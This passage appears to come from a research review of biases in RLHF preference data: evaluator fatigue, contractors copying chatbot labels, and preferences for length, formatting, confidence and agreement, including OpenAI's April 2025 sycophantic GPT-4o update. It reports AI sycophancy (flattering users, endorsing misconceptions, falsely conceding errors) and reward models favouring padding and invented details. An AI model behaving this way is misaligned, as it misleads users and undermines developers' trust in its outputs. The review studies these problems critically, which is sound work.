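If such strain affects a fraction f of judgments and changes the probability of choosing the comforting reply by δ, the overall share of judgments favoring that reply shifts by f × δ. For example, if it affects 20% of judgments and raises the probability by 15 percentage points, an even split becomes 53% to 47%. Collecting more judgments under the same conditions won't remove the shift.

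Evaluators at the same vendor may also share schedules and difficult material, so their judgments are not fully independent. In the paper's illustration, 1,000 evaluators work in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, and together provide about as much information as 48 independent people. These numbers are hypothetical, since nobody has directly measured the correlation among RLHF evaluators.

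The most direct test would be to check whether individual evaluators' choices drift during a session or after a run of distressing prompts. It would have to account for changes in the prompts, the model and the instructions. The records needed for this could also show effects of fatigue, but they usually belong to vendors and AI developers.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk therefore also propose an audit of finished models. It uses 200 prompts, 50 in each of four groups: trauma, loneliness, neutral questions, and cases on the border between emotional support and a safety refusal. Each model answers every prompt at least five times. Software then measures features such as how early a reply validates the user's feelings and how much of it offers advice or resources. If the hypothesis is right, unusually strong validation will appear on the distressing prompts but not on the neutral ones.

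They have not yet tested any of this on data. Their planned pilot would compare three training stages of Tulu 3, an open model. GPT-4o, rather than people, judged the new preference pairs for the model's DPO stage, so the pilot could show whether the measurements work but not whether tired or distressed evaluators changed a model. The evidence of strain comes mostly from content moderation, so the effect on preference data remains a plausible hypothesis.

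### When a chatbot does the judging

Some evaluators use a chatbot to do the task for them. Cox (2026) reported in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* that several OpenAI contractors were fired for this. One contractor said that colleagues used AI "all the time", according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work*, which summarizes Cox's report. Mercor, which supplies evaluators, said its contracts ban the practice and that it removes people who do it. Another contractor admitted to choosing answers at random or deliberately picking the worst one.

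These accounts show that crowdworkers use chatbots, but not how often. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed researchers who collect data from crowdworkers. Of the 100 who had collected written answers, 44 had noticed chatbot use, most often because of the writing style or unusually fast work. The paper also cites a 2025 study in which 34% of participants on the crowdwork site Prolific admitted using a chatbot for open-ended questions. All these figures concern written answers, so they don't measure what share of preference judgments come from chatbots.

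When workers only click on the better of two answers, they leave no writing to check for a chatbot's style. *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) proposes comparing workers' choices with each other and with labels that the buyer gets from a chatbot. Two attentive people should agree in ways that the chatbot's labels can't fully explain. If a worker's choices add nothing beyond those labels, the worker may have copied them. The method detected low-effort cheating in real crowdsourcing datasets.

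Even evaluators who look at the item can be influenced by a chatbot's suggestions. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) describes an experiment with 410 annotators, some of whom saw a language model's suggested labels for subjective tasks. Annotators who saw suggestions often adopted them and felt more confident, but they didn't work faster. When the researchers used the resulting labels to grade the model, its score for some categories rose by as much as 0.56 on a scale from 0 to 1.

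Copied labels also undermine majority voting. If five people judge independently and each is right 80% of the time, their majority is right 94% of the time. If all five copy one chatbot's labels, and the chatbot is also right 80% of the time, their majority is right only 80% of the time. Yet they all agree, so a vendor that uses agreement as a sign of quality will rate all five highly.

A label copied from a chatbot is not necessarily less accurate than a worker's own. In *Observational Equivalence*, language models agreed with the human reference labels about as well as the people who provided those labels agreed with one another, while crowdworkers agreed with the labels less. But a developer who pays for human judgments often wants an independent check on AI evaluators. If the workers have copied their answers from a similar chatbot, the developer is comparing one AI's judgments with another's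 and may mistake their agreement for human approval.

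## How a preference for long and formatted answers enters the data

A preference for length is the easiest systematic tendency to check for, because a program can count the words in both answers of every preference pair. If evaluators choose the longer answer more often than chance, they may be rewarding padding, but they may also be rewarding the extra information that longer answers often contain. Length bias is the part of the preference that the value of the extra content doesn't explain. For example, a summary of the beach post that mentions the first date, the cycling and the man's nerves is both longer and better than one that mentions only the beach.

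### Measuring the preference for length

The simplest measure is the share of pairs in which the longer answer won. This equals the accuracy of a rule that always predicts the longer answer will win, so 50% means length and choice are unrelated.

*Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) introduces a method that summarizes a preference dataset as a short list of rules. A language model reads individual pairs and proposes rules that would explain the choices, such as "select the more polite output". The method merges near-duplicates, and the model then applies each remaining rule to the pairs, voting for the first answer, the second answer, or "not relevant". The researchers count how many votes match the original choices. They applied the method to several sets of human judgments, including PRISM and votes from Chatbot Arena (now called Arena).

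Suppose the rule is "select the longer answer" and the model marks 40 of 100 pairs as not relevant because the lengths are too close. If the longer answer won 36 of the other 60, the rule's accuracy on those 60 is 60%. A program that counts characters would also pick an answer in the 40 close pairs. If it got half of those right, its accuracy would be 56% on the same set of 100 choices.

Another measure is the correlation between an answer's length and its score from a reward model. It describes the reward model rather than the evaluators, and it depends on whether answers are compared across prompts or only within the same prompt. The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the differences between scores for answers to the same prompt, so a reward model can score all answers to essay prompts higher than other answers without changing any predicted preference. If the essays are also longer, length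 and score will correlate across prompts even if length never affects a choice.

The difference can be large. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on AlpacaEval, a set of instructions for testing chat models. The absolute value of the correlation averaged 0.316 when they pooled all prompts, but only 0.103 among answers to the same prompt.

Neither the share nor the correlation can separate bias from the value of detail. To see why, suppose the log-odds that an evaluator chooses A over B are

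$$(q_A - q_B) + \gamma(\ell_A - \ell_B)$$

where q is the quality of an answer, ℓ is its length in hundreds of words, and γ is the evaluator's length bias. Suppose also that 100 extra words usually add an amount a to an answer's quality. Ordinary preference pairs then reveal only the sum a + γ. If that sum is 0.4, an answer that is 100 words longer wins about 60% of the time. The evaluators might have no bias and the extra words might be worth 0.4. The words might also be worth nothing, in which case the whole effect is bias. Or the words might be worth 0.6 to evaluators who slightly dislike length, with γ at −0.2.

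All three explanations predict the same choices for pairs of this kind, so collecting more such pairs doesn't help. Comparing two answers with the same content but different lengths isolates the effect of length, because the quality terms cancel and any remaining preference is due to length. The cancellation is only approximate, since a longer wording can also be clearer or more tedious.

### How large the skew is

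Three studies measured the skew in existing or newly collected judgments. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) applied the longer-answer rule to three public datasets. In *PARIKSHA* (Watts, Gumma and colleagues, 2024), native speakers of ten Indian languages and GPT-4 judged the same pairs of answers from 30 models. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (Oprea and Bâra, 2026) compared the lengths of chosen and rejected texts in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public set of about 169,000 preference pairs.

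| Data | Source of the choices | Preference for the longer answer |
|---|---|---|
| WebGPT, answers to open-ended questions (Singhal and colleagues) | Human evaluators | Longer answer won 55.7% of pairs |
| PARIKSHA, questions on health, finance and local culture (Watts and colleagues) | Human evaluators, three per pair | Slightly stronger than GPT-4's, which was about 60% when lengths differed by 40 to 100 words |
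| HH-RLHF, conversations with an assistant (Oprea and Bâra) | Human evaluators | Chosen text longer by 16 characters, or 2.87 words, on average |
| Stack, technical questions from StackExchange (Singhal and colleagues) | Website users' upvotes | Longer answer won 59.6% of pairs |
| RLCD, assistant conversations (Singhal and colleagues) | No evaluator; the prompts used to generate the answers determined the labels | Longer answer won 63.1% of pairs |

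People's preference for longer answers is modest in all of these datasets. They also accept a shorter answer when it is better. In the editing experiment by Stiennon and colleagues, evaluators mostly preferred the improved summaries even when the edits had shortened them.

The skew is strongest in RLCD, where nobody judged the answers. Its creators produced the worse answer in each pair by adding an instruction such as "generate unhelpful outputs" to the prompt. A model that follows this instruction probably writes less. A dataset can therefore favour long answers because of how the pairs were made, even if no person preferred them.

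In PARIKSHA, the preference for longer answers grew with the difference in length but weakened when one answer was more than 100 words longer. Watts and colleagues suspect that some of the longest answers contained gibberish, because many of the models wrote poorly in these languages. The pairs also mixed weak models with strong ones. If the stronger models tended to write more, part of the preference for length was a preference for better answers. This problem affects the comparison with GPT-4 less, because GPT-4 and the human evaluators judged the same pairs. That comparison gives little reason to expect that replacing the human evaluators with GPT-4 would have removed the preference for length.

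In HH-RLHF, chosen texts average 956 characters and rejected ones 940, a difference of 1.7%. These totals probably include the conversation before the final reply, which is identical in both versions. If so, the difference is a larger percentage of the reply alone. Larger differences between individual pairs could also cancel out in the average, although Oprea and Bâra found that most pairs differed little in length. When they gave a reward model the length as an additional input, its accuracy in predicting choices rose from 72% to 75%. Adding a toxicity score instead raised it to 78%.

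### Training on length alone

Singhal and colleagues showed how much a reward model can rely on length. They used PPO to train Llama models with 7 billion parameters on each of three datasets. The average answer grew from 100 to 230 tokens (words or pieces of words) on WebGPT, from 203 to 257 on Stack, and from 59 to 94 on RLCD, and the reward rose on all three.

To find out how much of the increase came from length, the researchers sorted answers into bands 20 tokens wide and compared the scores before and after training within each band. If training had improved the answers in other ways, a 110-token answer should score higher afterwards than a 110-token answer did before. Improvements within bands accounted for 2% of the total gain on WebGPT, 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack. The rest came from answers moving into longer bands.

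The 2% figure is not very reliable because few WebGPT answers from before and after training had similar lengths. In a run with a stronger KL penalty, which kept answers shorter, the figure was 15%. On Stack, the starting model's answers were already near the maximum length, so there was less room to increase reward by lengthening them.

The researchers then discarded the learned reward model and gave the policy a reward that depended only on length:

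$$R(y) = 1 - \left|\frac{\mathrm{length}(y)}{L} - 1\right|$$

L is a target length, which is 156 tokens for WebGPT. An answer of 156 tokens scores 1, while answers of 78 and 234 tokens both score 0.5. The score does not depend on whether the answer is true or addresses the question.

AI evaluators compared the resulting answers with those of the starting model on 500 prompts per dataset. The table shows the share of comparisons each method won. The last column is a control that uses the longest of eight answers from the starting model, without further training.

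| Dataset | Learned reward model | Length-only reward | Longest of eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 58% | 56% | 48% |
| Stack | 58% | 59% | 57% |
| RLCD | 63% | 64% | 52% |

The length-only reward did about as well as the learned one. Singhal and colleagues warn that the AI evaluators may prefer long answers, but the control suggests that such a preference wouldn't fully explain the result. In the control on WebGPT, which selected the longest of eight answers, the selected answers averaged 141 tokens and won slightly less than half of their comparisons. Answers from the policy trained on length were shorter, averaging 118 tokens, yet won 56%.

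Training toward a target length therefore seems to have changed the content too. Singhal and colleagues think the KL penalty is the reason. Repetitive filler is improbable under the starting model, so the penalty discourages it, and the policy has to reach the target by describing things more fully. When they removed the penalty, the WebGPT and RLCD answers became even longer but won only 53% and 51% of comparisons. If this explanation is right, some of the added length was useful. The results still count against the learned reward models, which did no better overall than a reward based only on token count. AI evaluators judged all of these comparisons, and people might have noticed improvements that the AI evaluators missed.

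The reward models learned a stronger link with length than annotators' choices alone would suggest. In WebGPT, the longer answer won only 55.7% of pairs, but length and reward had a correlation of 0.72 among eight answers to the same prompt. The reward model gave nearly equal scores to the two answers in most training pairs, which means it had learned little from them. When it confidently preferred one answer, it usually picked the longer one, whether that choice was right or wrong. Length seems to have been the easiest pattern to learn, and further training can enlarge even a small skew.

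### Newer reward models can penalize length

The 2023 results don't describe every current reward model. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five current models, including several near the top of a public leaderboard, using comparisons that keep correctness fixed.

The researchers used school mathematics problems, where an answer can become much longer without becoming less correct. For each problem, a Llama model generated a wrong solution, averaging 184 words, and a correct one, averaging 171. The same model then expanded the correct solution to an average of 477 words. They measured how often each reward model preferred the correct solution to the wrong one, first using the short version of the correct solution and then the long one. A reward model without length bias should do equally well in both cases.

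All five reward models showed a length bias, but in different directions. The oldest, based on DeBERTa, chose the correct solution at a high rate when it was long but did no better than chance when it was short. Anyone who tested it only on long correct solutions could mistake this bias for mathematical ability. Several newer reward models did worse when the correct solution was long, and sometimes preferred a short wrong answer to it. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for verbosity, and Fein and colleagues think this went too far.

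The correlation between a reward model's scores and answer length can also mislead. Fein and colleagues count Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, one of the newer models, among those that overcorrect. Yet on RewardBench 2, a broad test of reward models, its scores had a positive correlation of 0.267 with length. If the better answers in that test also tend to be longer, a reward model can score longer answers higher overall and still penalize extra words that add nothing. A developer who looked only at the correlation might try to reduce it and make the penalty worse.

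Fein and colleagues used no human evaluators in these tests, so the results don't show whether people would make the same mistakes. A student might reasonably prefer a 171-word solution to a 477-word one when both are correct, but it is a problem when a wrong solution wins because it is shorter.

### Lists, bold text and writing style

Formatting raises the same difficulty, because a numbered list makes a recipe easier to follow but can also make a thin answer look thorough. After reading some of the comparisons, Watts and colleagues remarked that people tended to prefer friendlier answers, meaning ones with good formatting, colloquial language and explanations with examples. They didn't count these features separately, so some of the apparent preference for formatting could be a preference for useful examples.

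One way to separate the effect of style from a model's strength is to add style features to the Bradley-Terry formula, as Arena does in its style-controlled rankings. The calculation estimates each model's strength and how much votes depend on differences in length and in formatting such as headers, bold text and lists. The ranking then compares the models as if their answers had the same style.

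Suppose one model beats another in 60% of votes, which corresponds to log-odds of 0.41. If its answers are usually longer, and the calculation attributes 0.25 of the 0.41 to length, the remaining 0.16 corresponds to a win rate of about 54%. This kind of analysis is valuable because the votes come from people, but it doesn't hold content fixed. If the winning model's answers were longer because they included a worked example that users needed, the adjustment removes credit for a real improvement.

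A stricter test gives the worse answer the more attractive style, so a reward model that relies on appearance will pick the wrong one. Lamparth and colleagues describe a benchmark, RM-Bench, that includes pairs in which the worse answer has the more favourable length or the more appealing Markdown, the simple code that chat applications turn into headings, lists and bold text.

Reward models can also favour formatting that evaluators are unlikely to want. Lamparth and colleagues cite a 2026 audit by Wang and colleagues of the same Skywork model that Fein and colleagues tested. The auditors rewrote answers to add or remove one feature, then compared the reward model's scores with a strong AI evaluator's verdicts. Of the 17 features tested, the reward model favoured 10 that the AI evaluator disliked, including triple spaces between words, invented supporting details and a made-up quotation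 from a named official. The rewrites kept the length the same, so a preference for longer answers can't explain these scores.

Broader habits of writing, such as how a model opens an answer or lays out its points, may matter too. Fein and colleagues tested whether reward models favour text that resembles the writing of particular language models. For each of 4,800 answers, they measured resemblance to a given model by comparing the answer's probability under that model with its median probability under the others in a panel of ten. The correlation between resemblance and reward averaged only about 0.1 in absolute value, but for individual language models it reached 0.2 to 0.4 in either direction. The newest reward models were affected about as much as the oldest. The measure combines formatting with vocabulary and everything else that distinguishes one model's text from another's, so it can't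 show which habits affected the reward.

### How much length is legitimate?

Longer answers are often better, and some users ask for detail. A reward model that ignored length would therefore make mistakes unless it could recognize everything useful in the extra words. Fein and colleagues accept that scores may be related to length, but they want length to make no difference when correctness is the same, so that verbosity alone can't make a wrong answer win.

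Lamparth and colleagues define spurious features more generally. A feature is spurious if, for a given prompt and given values of the other measured features, knowing it doesn't change the expected true reward. The number of spaces between words is a likely example. Length in ordinary answers often doesn't meet this definition, because it is related to aspects of quality that the other measured features don't capture. They acknowledge that the definition may therefore treat length as relevant even when part of its influence is bias.

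Their analysis of personal advice shows that an answer's length can carry information about its content. They examined 14,375 answers from eight language models to posts on a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Reddit users had judged every poster to be at fault. Answers that an AI evaluator classed as endorsing the poster were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after accounting for the model and the prompt. Perhaps explaining to people why they were wrong takes more words. A reward model that favoured short answers here could favour the ones that tell people what they want to hear, which is one danger of correcting for length alone.

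The right length also varies with the request. Suppose half the prompts ask for a thorough explanation and half for a quick fact, and the longer answer is better in 80% of the first group and 40% of the second. An evaluator who always picks the better answer will choose the longer one 60% of the time overall, without any length bias. A second evaluator, who ignores the request and picks the longer answer 60% of the time in both groups, has the same overall rate but chooses too many short explanations and too many long answers to requests for a quick fact.

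Grouping the pairs by what the user asked for would show the difference between these two evaluators. To measure the bias itself, developers could show evaluators an answer and a padded version that adds no facts, examples or explanation. Some evaluators would see the pair after a request for a quick reply, and others after a request for detail. If evaluators chose the padded version more than half the time even when the user had asked for a quick reply, it would be hard to argue that they chose it for its information.

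## How a preference for confidence and agreement enters the data

Confidence bias is harder to catch than length bias because whether an answer's confidence is justified depends on whether the answer is correct, which is often what the developer is paying the evaluator to find out. Bias toward agreement is hard to catch for the same reason. A reply that endorses the user's claim is helpful if the claim is true and sycophantic if it is false, so nobody can count sycophantic replies without first checking the claims.

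An evaluator who can't check an answer has to judge it by other signs, such as how confident it sounds or how well it fits what she already believes. Both can be reasonable guides. Suppose people sound confident in 80% of their correct statements and 40% of their wrong ones. An evaluator who initially thinks a statement is equally likely to be right or wrong should give it a 67% chance of being correct if it sounds confident. But a language model can easily sound confident about everything. If it does, its tone doesn't help distinguish correct answers from wrong ones, and an evaluator who still trusts the tone will approve wrong answers she might otherwise have questioned. Relying on her existing beliefs works well on subjects where she is usually right, but not where she most needs correcting.

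Fixing length bias doesn't solve this and may make it worse. In one training run by Lamparth and colleagues, a length penalty made the model overconfident.

### What evaluators miss in assertive answers

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) examined how tone affects evaluators. They first tested which errors lower an overall rating. One group of crowdworkers marked 900 texts, most of them by language models, for ten types of error. A different group rated the same texts from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the rating most. Factual errors and misstatements of information in the prompt lowered it much less.

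The crowdworkers also found it hard to judge facts separately from general quality. As an attention check, the researchers sometimes showed them an answer to a different prompt. The crowdworkers rightly marked these answers as irrelevant, but they also marked them as factually wrong more often, although their instructions told them to judge the facts regardless of the request.

For the main experiment, the researchers gave the models instructions about tone. One told the model to be authoritative and persuasive, as if it knew the topic well. Another told it to be cautious and uncertain, as if the topic were unfamiliar. The prompts asked for news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, and the crowdworkers saw only the prompts and the answers. One group rated overall quality, a second marked errors, and a third rated how assertive and complex the answers were. The assertiveness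 ratings confirmed that the instructions had worked. The researchers also checked 300 answers themselves for each type of error, to estimate the true number of errors.

| Hidden instruction | Answers with factual errors, according to crowdworkers | According to the authors | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Be cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 5.4 points |
| None about tone | 4.3% | 20.3% | 16.1 points |
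| Be assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 22.3 points |

As the answers became more assertive, the crowdworkers reported fewer factual errors while the authors found more. The crowdworkers also missed more cases where assertive answers misstated the prompt.

They were instructed to look facts up on Google or Wikipedia. But they earned 60 pence for checking a pair of answers, and their median pay of more than £13 an hour implies that a pair typically took less than three minutes, which left little time for looking anything up.

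The authors' error rates come from small samples. Two other instructions varied the complexity of the language, so the 300 checked answers covered five conditions, with about 60 answers in each. The percentages are consistent with 14 errors in 57 assertive answers, 12 in 59 with no instruction about tone, and 6 in 48 cautious ones. With so few errors, the difference between the last two rows of the table could be due to chance. The difference between cautious and assertive answers is larger and less likely to be due to chance. The authors also knew what they were testing, and they acknowledge that their labels are not strictly unbiased.

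The cautious instruction also raised the share of refusals from 3.5% to 24%. Because a refusal contains few facts to get wrong, Hosking and colleagues left refusals out of the error rates, though they report that including them did not significantly change the conclusions. The remaining answers still aren't fully comparable, because the cautious ones tended to be shorter and to make fewer factual claims. Some were also less useful. When asked how to make sloe gin, one model wrote that it didn't know much about it and described how to make ordinary gin instead.

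This also complicates the study's finding of a 0.68 correlation between assertiveness and overall quality. People may like an assertive tone, or they may perceive a good answer as assertive. Telling a model to act as if the topic were unfamiliar may also make its answers worse, in which case they would deserve their low ratings. The correlation alone can't distinguish between these explanations. But assertiveness and rated quality don't always go together, since answers from Cohere's Command 52B were less assertive than Llama 2's at the same level of rated quality.

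### Reward models and expressions of doubt

Several studies of reward models have isolated the effect of tone by keeping the answer the same and changing only how confident it sounds.

Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, took pairs of better and worse answers from a standard test set and added confidence scores to them. Each answer appeared once with a high score (7 to 10) and once with a low one (0 to 3). A conventional reward model and the implicit reward of a model trained with DPO both consistently favoured the high-score version of an answer, even when it was the worse answer in its pair. When the better answer had a low score and the worse answer a high one, both models picked the worse answer much more often than they did without the scores.

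Leng and colleagues point out that existing preference data rarely contain confidence scores of this kind. Few evaluators can therefore have rewarded them directly. The reward models may have applied a general preference for certainty to an unfamiliar format. They may also have treated a high confidence score as a high grade for the answer.

Fein and colleagues used more natural wording. They took answers to questions in mathematics, common sense and general knowledge, and added an opening such as "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". A good reward model should rank the four possible versions in this order:

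$$r(\text{correct, direct}) \ge r(\text{correct, hedged}) \ge r(\text{wrong, hedged}) \ge r(\text{wrong, direct})$$

All five reward models they tested got the last comparison wrong, significantly preferring a direct wrong answer to a hedged one. When the researchers hedged only the correct answer, the models' accuracy at picking it over wrong answers fell by 22.6% on average. The penalty for hedging was often large enough that a wrong answer scored higher, though some penalty is reasonable because needless doubt makes a correct answer less useful to the reader. All five models erred in the same direction on hedging, although their length biases ran in different directions.

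*Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) describes earlier work in which reward models scored plain statements highest, statements with strengthening words lower, and hedged statements lowest. On that evidence, a model would score higher for stating "The capital is Tarawa" than for adding that it is absolutely certain. Developers who search a model's answers for words like "definitely" would therefore miss much of the unjustified confidence.

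None of these experiments asked people to choose between the versions, so they don't show how strongly human evaluators penalize hedging. A reward model can exaggerate a bias in its training data, as some do with length, and developers may also have trained it partly on AI evaluators' judgments.

### What users do with a confident answer

Users instead decide whether to act on an answer or check it. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, measured this with bilingual speakers of English and either French, German or Japanese, 45 for each language pair. Each participant saw 30 hard geography questions in English and 30 in the other language, along with only the opening words of a model's reply to each, such as "I think it's...". Participants chose whether to rely on the reply or look up the answer themselves.

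Participants relied on openings that expressed strong certainty 65% of the time on average, ranging from 55% in French to 79% in Japanese. They relied even more on plain openings such as "The answer is..." than on emphatic ones. The reward models similarly gave plain statements the highest scores.

Rathi and colleagues also prompted three models from 2024 to answer multiple-choice questions with an expression of certainty or doubt. Of the answers worded with strong certainty, 15% were wrong for GPT-4o, and 39% and 49% were wrong for two Llama models. To estimate the risk that a person accepts a wrong answer, or over-reliance, they multiplied the share of strongly worded answers that participants relied on by the share of strongly worded answers that were wrong. For GPT-4o in English, these shares were 66.3% and 11.3%, which gives a risk of 7.5%. The estimated risk in Japanese was 11.7%.

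GPT-4o hedged more often in Japanese than in English, but the participants were also more willing to rely on hedged replies in Japanese, so the additional hedges were less effective as warnings.

The multiplication assumes that people would rely on a model's wrong answers as often as on its right ones, and that the rate for geography trivia holds for other questions. If 85% of confident replies are right, it can also make sense to save time by accepting most of them without checking. The experiment shows that wording influences whether people check an answer, which also matters for evaluators who use AI assistants. It doesn't show which answers people would rate more highly, and the participants' decisions did not become training data.

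### Agreement in human preference data

Language models often defer to their users. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) documented this behavior in five assistants of the time in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. Accuracy fell by up to 27% when a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, and Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions when a user questioned its answers.

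To find out whether human judgments encouraged this, the researchers took 15,000 preference pairs from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF. GPT-4 compared the two answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more empathetic or closer to the user's beliefs. A statistical model then predicted the evaluators' choices from these features:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\Big(\sum_i \alpha_i \phi_i\Big)$$

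Here φ is 1 if answer A has more of a feature, −1 if B does, and 0 if neither does. The weight α measures how much the feature matters when the other features are equal. The model correctly predicted 71.3% of choices in pairs it had not seen, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

No feature changed the probability of winning by more than about six percentage points, so an answer that differed from its rival in only one feature would win at most about 56% of the time. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, though not always the strongest. The evaluators also favoured truthful answers. Training can enlarge even a small effect like this under conditions that Shapira and colleagues derive.

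For a second experiment, the researchers collected 266 misconceptions and wrote prompts in which a user states one and asks for a comment. They compared two truthful replies, a bare correction and a correction with an explanation, with a reply that agrees with the misconception. For the agreeing reply, they generated 4,096 candidates and kept the one that a reward model scored highest, so it was unusually persuasive.

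The reward model behind Claude 2 preferred a reply that agreed with a user's misconception to a bare correction 95% of the time. Much of that preference may have been for detail, because the bare corrections gave no reasons. When the correction included an explanation, the reward model usually preferred the correction. Even then, it chose the agreeing reply for 45% of the hardest misconceptions, the ones Claude 2 was most likely to accept as true.

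Five crowdworkers judged each pair. They also tended to prefer the explained corrections, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. They had no internet access and didn't hold the misconceptions themselves, so their mistakes show that a well-written falsehood can persuade someone who doesn't already believe it and can't check it. The results don't show how people react when a model contradicts their own beliefs, which might well produce a stronger preference for agreement.

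Sharma and colleagues attribute only some sycophancy to human feedback. Claude 2 was already sycophantic when reinforcement learning began, so pretraining or imitation of example answers probably contributed.

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta later tested the explanation on three sets of human judgments in *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026). They used an AI evaluator, Gemini 3 Flash, to rate each answer on a seven-step scale from strongly challenging the user's claim to explicitly endorsing it, and to judge whether the claim was valid. The table shows how the chosen answer compared with the rejected one.

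| Data | Who chose | Chosen answer more agreeable | Equal | Less agreeable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers imagining that they had written the request | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| Chatbot Arena | Users of a public comparison site | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

Excluding ties, the more agreeable answer won about 59% of the time in the first two datasets and 52% in the third. Unlike the earlier regression results, these figures aren't adjusted for other features, so they may partly reflect differences in tone or detail.

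Much of the preference for agreement was appropriate. In all three datasets, when a user made a valid factual claim, the chosen answer was more likely to be the more agreeable one. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data offer little evidence that evaluators generally like flattery. They also note that reasonable judgments could still mislead a reward model. If most users' claims in a dataset are valid, evaluators will often be right to choose the agreeing answer, but the model may learn to favor agreement even with false claims.

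### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In an update to GPT-4o, OpenAI gave users' reactions more influence over training. According to OpenAI, the resulting model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

OpenAI published two accounts within days. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and too little to how people's interactions with the chatbot develop over time. The second explained that the update included a reward based on users' thumbs up and down, as well as changes to how the model used memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested individually, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the influence of the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

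Suppose the main signal scores a frank answer one point above a flattering one, while the thumbs signal scores the flattering answer 1.5 points higher. If the thumbs signal has half the main signal's weight, the frank answer leads by 0.25 points. At 80% of the main signal's weight, the flattering answer leads by 0.2, so training now favors the flattering answer even though the main signal hasn't changed. OpenAI has not published the real weights or a comparison with the same update without the thumbs data, so outsiders can't tell how much that signal contributed.

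OpenAI's tests before launch missed the problem. Its standard evaluations covered skills such as mathematics and coding, as well as chat and personality. The results generally looked good, but none of the evaluations required for launch measured sycophancy. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, yet the experts who tried the new version didn't name it as a problem. Some were more concerned about changes in tone and style.

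The trial with a small number of users had a more basic weakness, because OpenAI judged the new model by thumbs up and down, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. If users' liking for agreement had biased the new reward signal, the same liking would also improve the trial's results, so the trial could show that people enjoyed the new model but not that its answers were good for them.

OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday, April 24, and finished it the next day. By Sunday it was clear that something was wrong, and that night the company changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation, to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. It then promised to add tests for sycophancy to its launch process, to let concerns about behaviour block a launch even when user metrics look good, and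 to give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

### How a thumbs-up differs from a paid comparison

A paid evaluator usually sees two answers to the same prompt. If one endorses a mistaken claim and the other corrects it, she can see from the disagreement that there is something to check. A user who clicks thumbs up has normally seen only one answer. If that answer flatters the user by endorsing the mistake, the user sees no sign that a franker one was possible.

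The user also has a personal stake in the answer. Someone who describes a quarrel with his sister and asks whether he was right wants a particular answer, while a paid evaluator has no part in the quarrel and follows written instructions about what to reward. The user is also unlikely to notice the flattery. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites research in which participants trusted sycophantic models more and rated them as less biased.

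The Meta study offers some evidence that judges' role in the conversation affects how much they favor agreement. When users made invalid claims about moral or personal matters, voters on Chatbot Arena chose the more agreeable answer 23.4 percentage points more often than the less agreeable one. The margin was 3.4 points among the crowdworkers of HH-RLHF, who only imagined being the user, and −2.3 in Community Alignment. When more depended on the claim, the Arena voters' overall preference for agreement grew from 7.8 to 16.3 points, while the crowdworkers' shrank from 12.5 to 2.9. The datasets also differ in their prompts, models and instructions, so the judges' personal stake may explain only part of the difference. Arena voters also compare two answers, which gives them a warning that users rating a single reply don't get.

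Users also know things that a paid evaluator can't, such as what they meant by the question and sometimes whether the suggested fix worked. OpenAI still considers the thumbs data often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. A thumbs-up is harder to interpret, since users may click it because the answer solved their problem or because it told them what they wanted to hear.

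## How training enlarges a small bias

The evaluators behind Anthropic's helpfulness data were only a few percentage points more likely to favour answers that matched the user's beliefs. Shapira and colleagues show mathematically how training could turn such a preference into pronounced sycophancy. The preference creates a gap in reward, which optimization turns into a much larger change in what the model writes.

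The analysis covers prompts in which the user conveys a false belief. In one, the user asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise and guesses that it can. An answer either agrees with the false belief (A = 1) or doesn't (A = 0), and a policy's sycophancy is its average probability of agreeing on such prompts.

### From evaluators' choices to a reward gap

Suppose evaluators prefer an agreeing answer about muscle to a correction 55% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a reward model that fits their choices perfectly will score the agreeing answer higher by ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.20 points.

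Real answers of each kind differ, so Shapira and colleagues average over many pairs. Their bias statistic is

$$B(x) = \mathbb{E}\left[\ln \frac{P_x(y_1 \succ y_0)}{1 - P_x(y_1 \succ y_0)}\right]$$

where y₁ is an agreeing answer and y₀ a correction, both drawn from what the starting model would write, and P is the probability that evaluators prefer y₁. If the evaluators' preferences fit the Bradley-Terry formula, B equals the mean reward gap, which is the average reward of agreeing answers minus the average reward of corrections.

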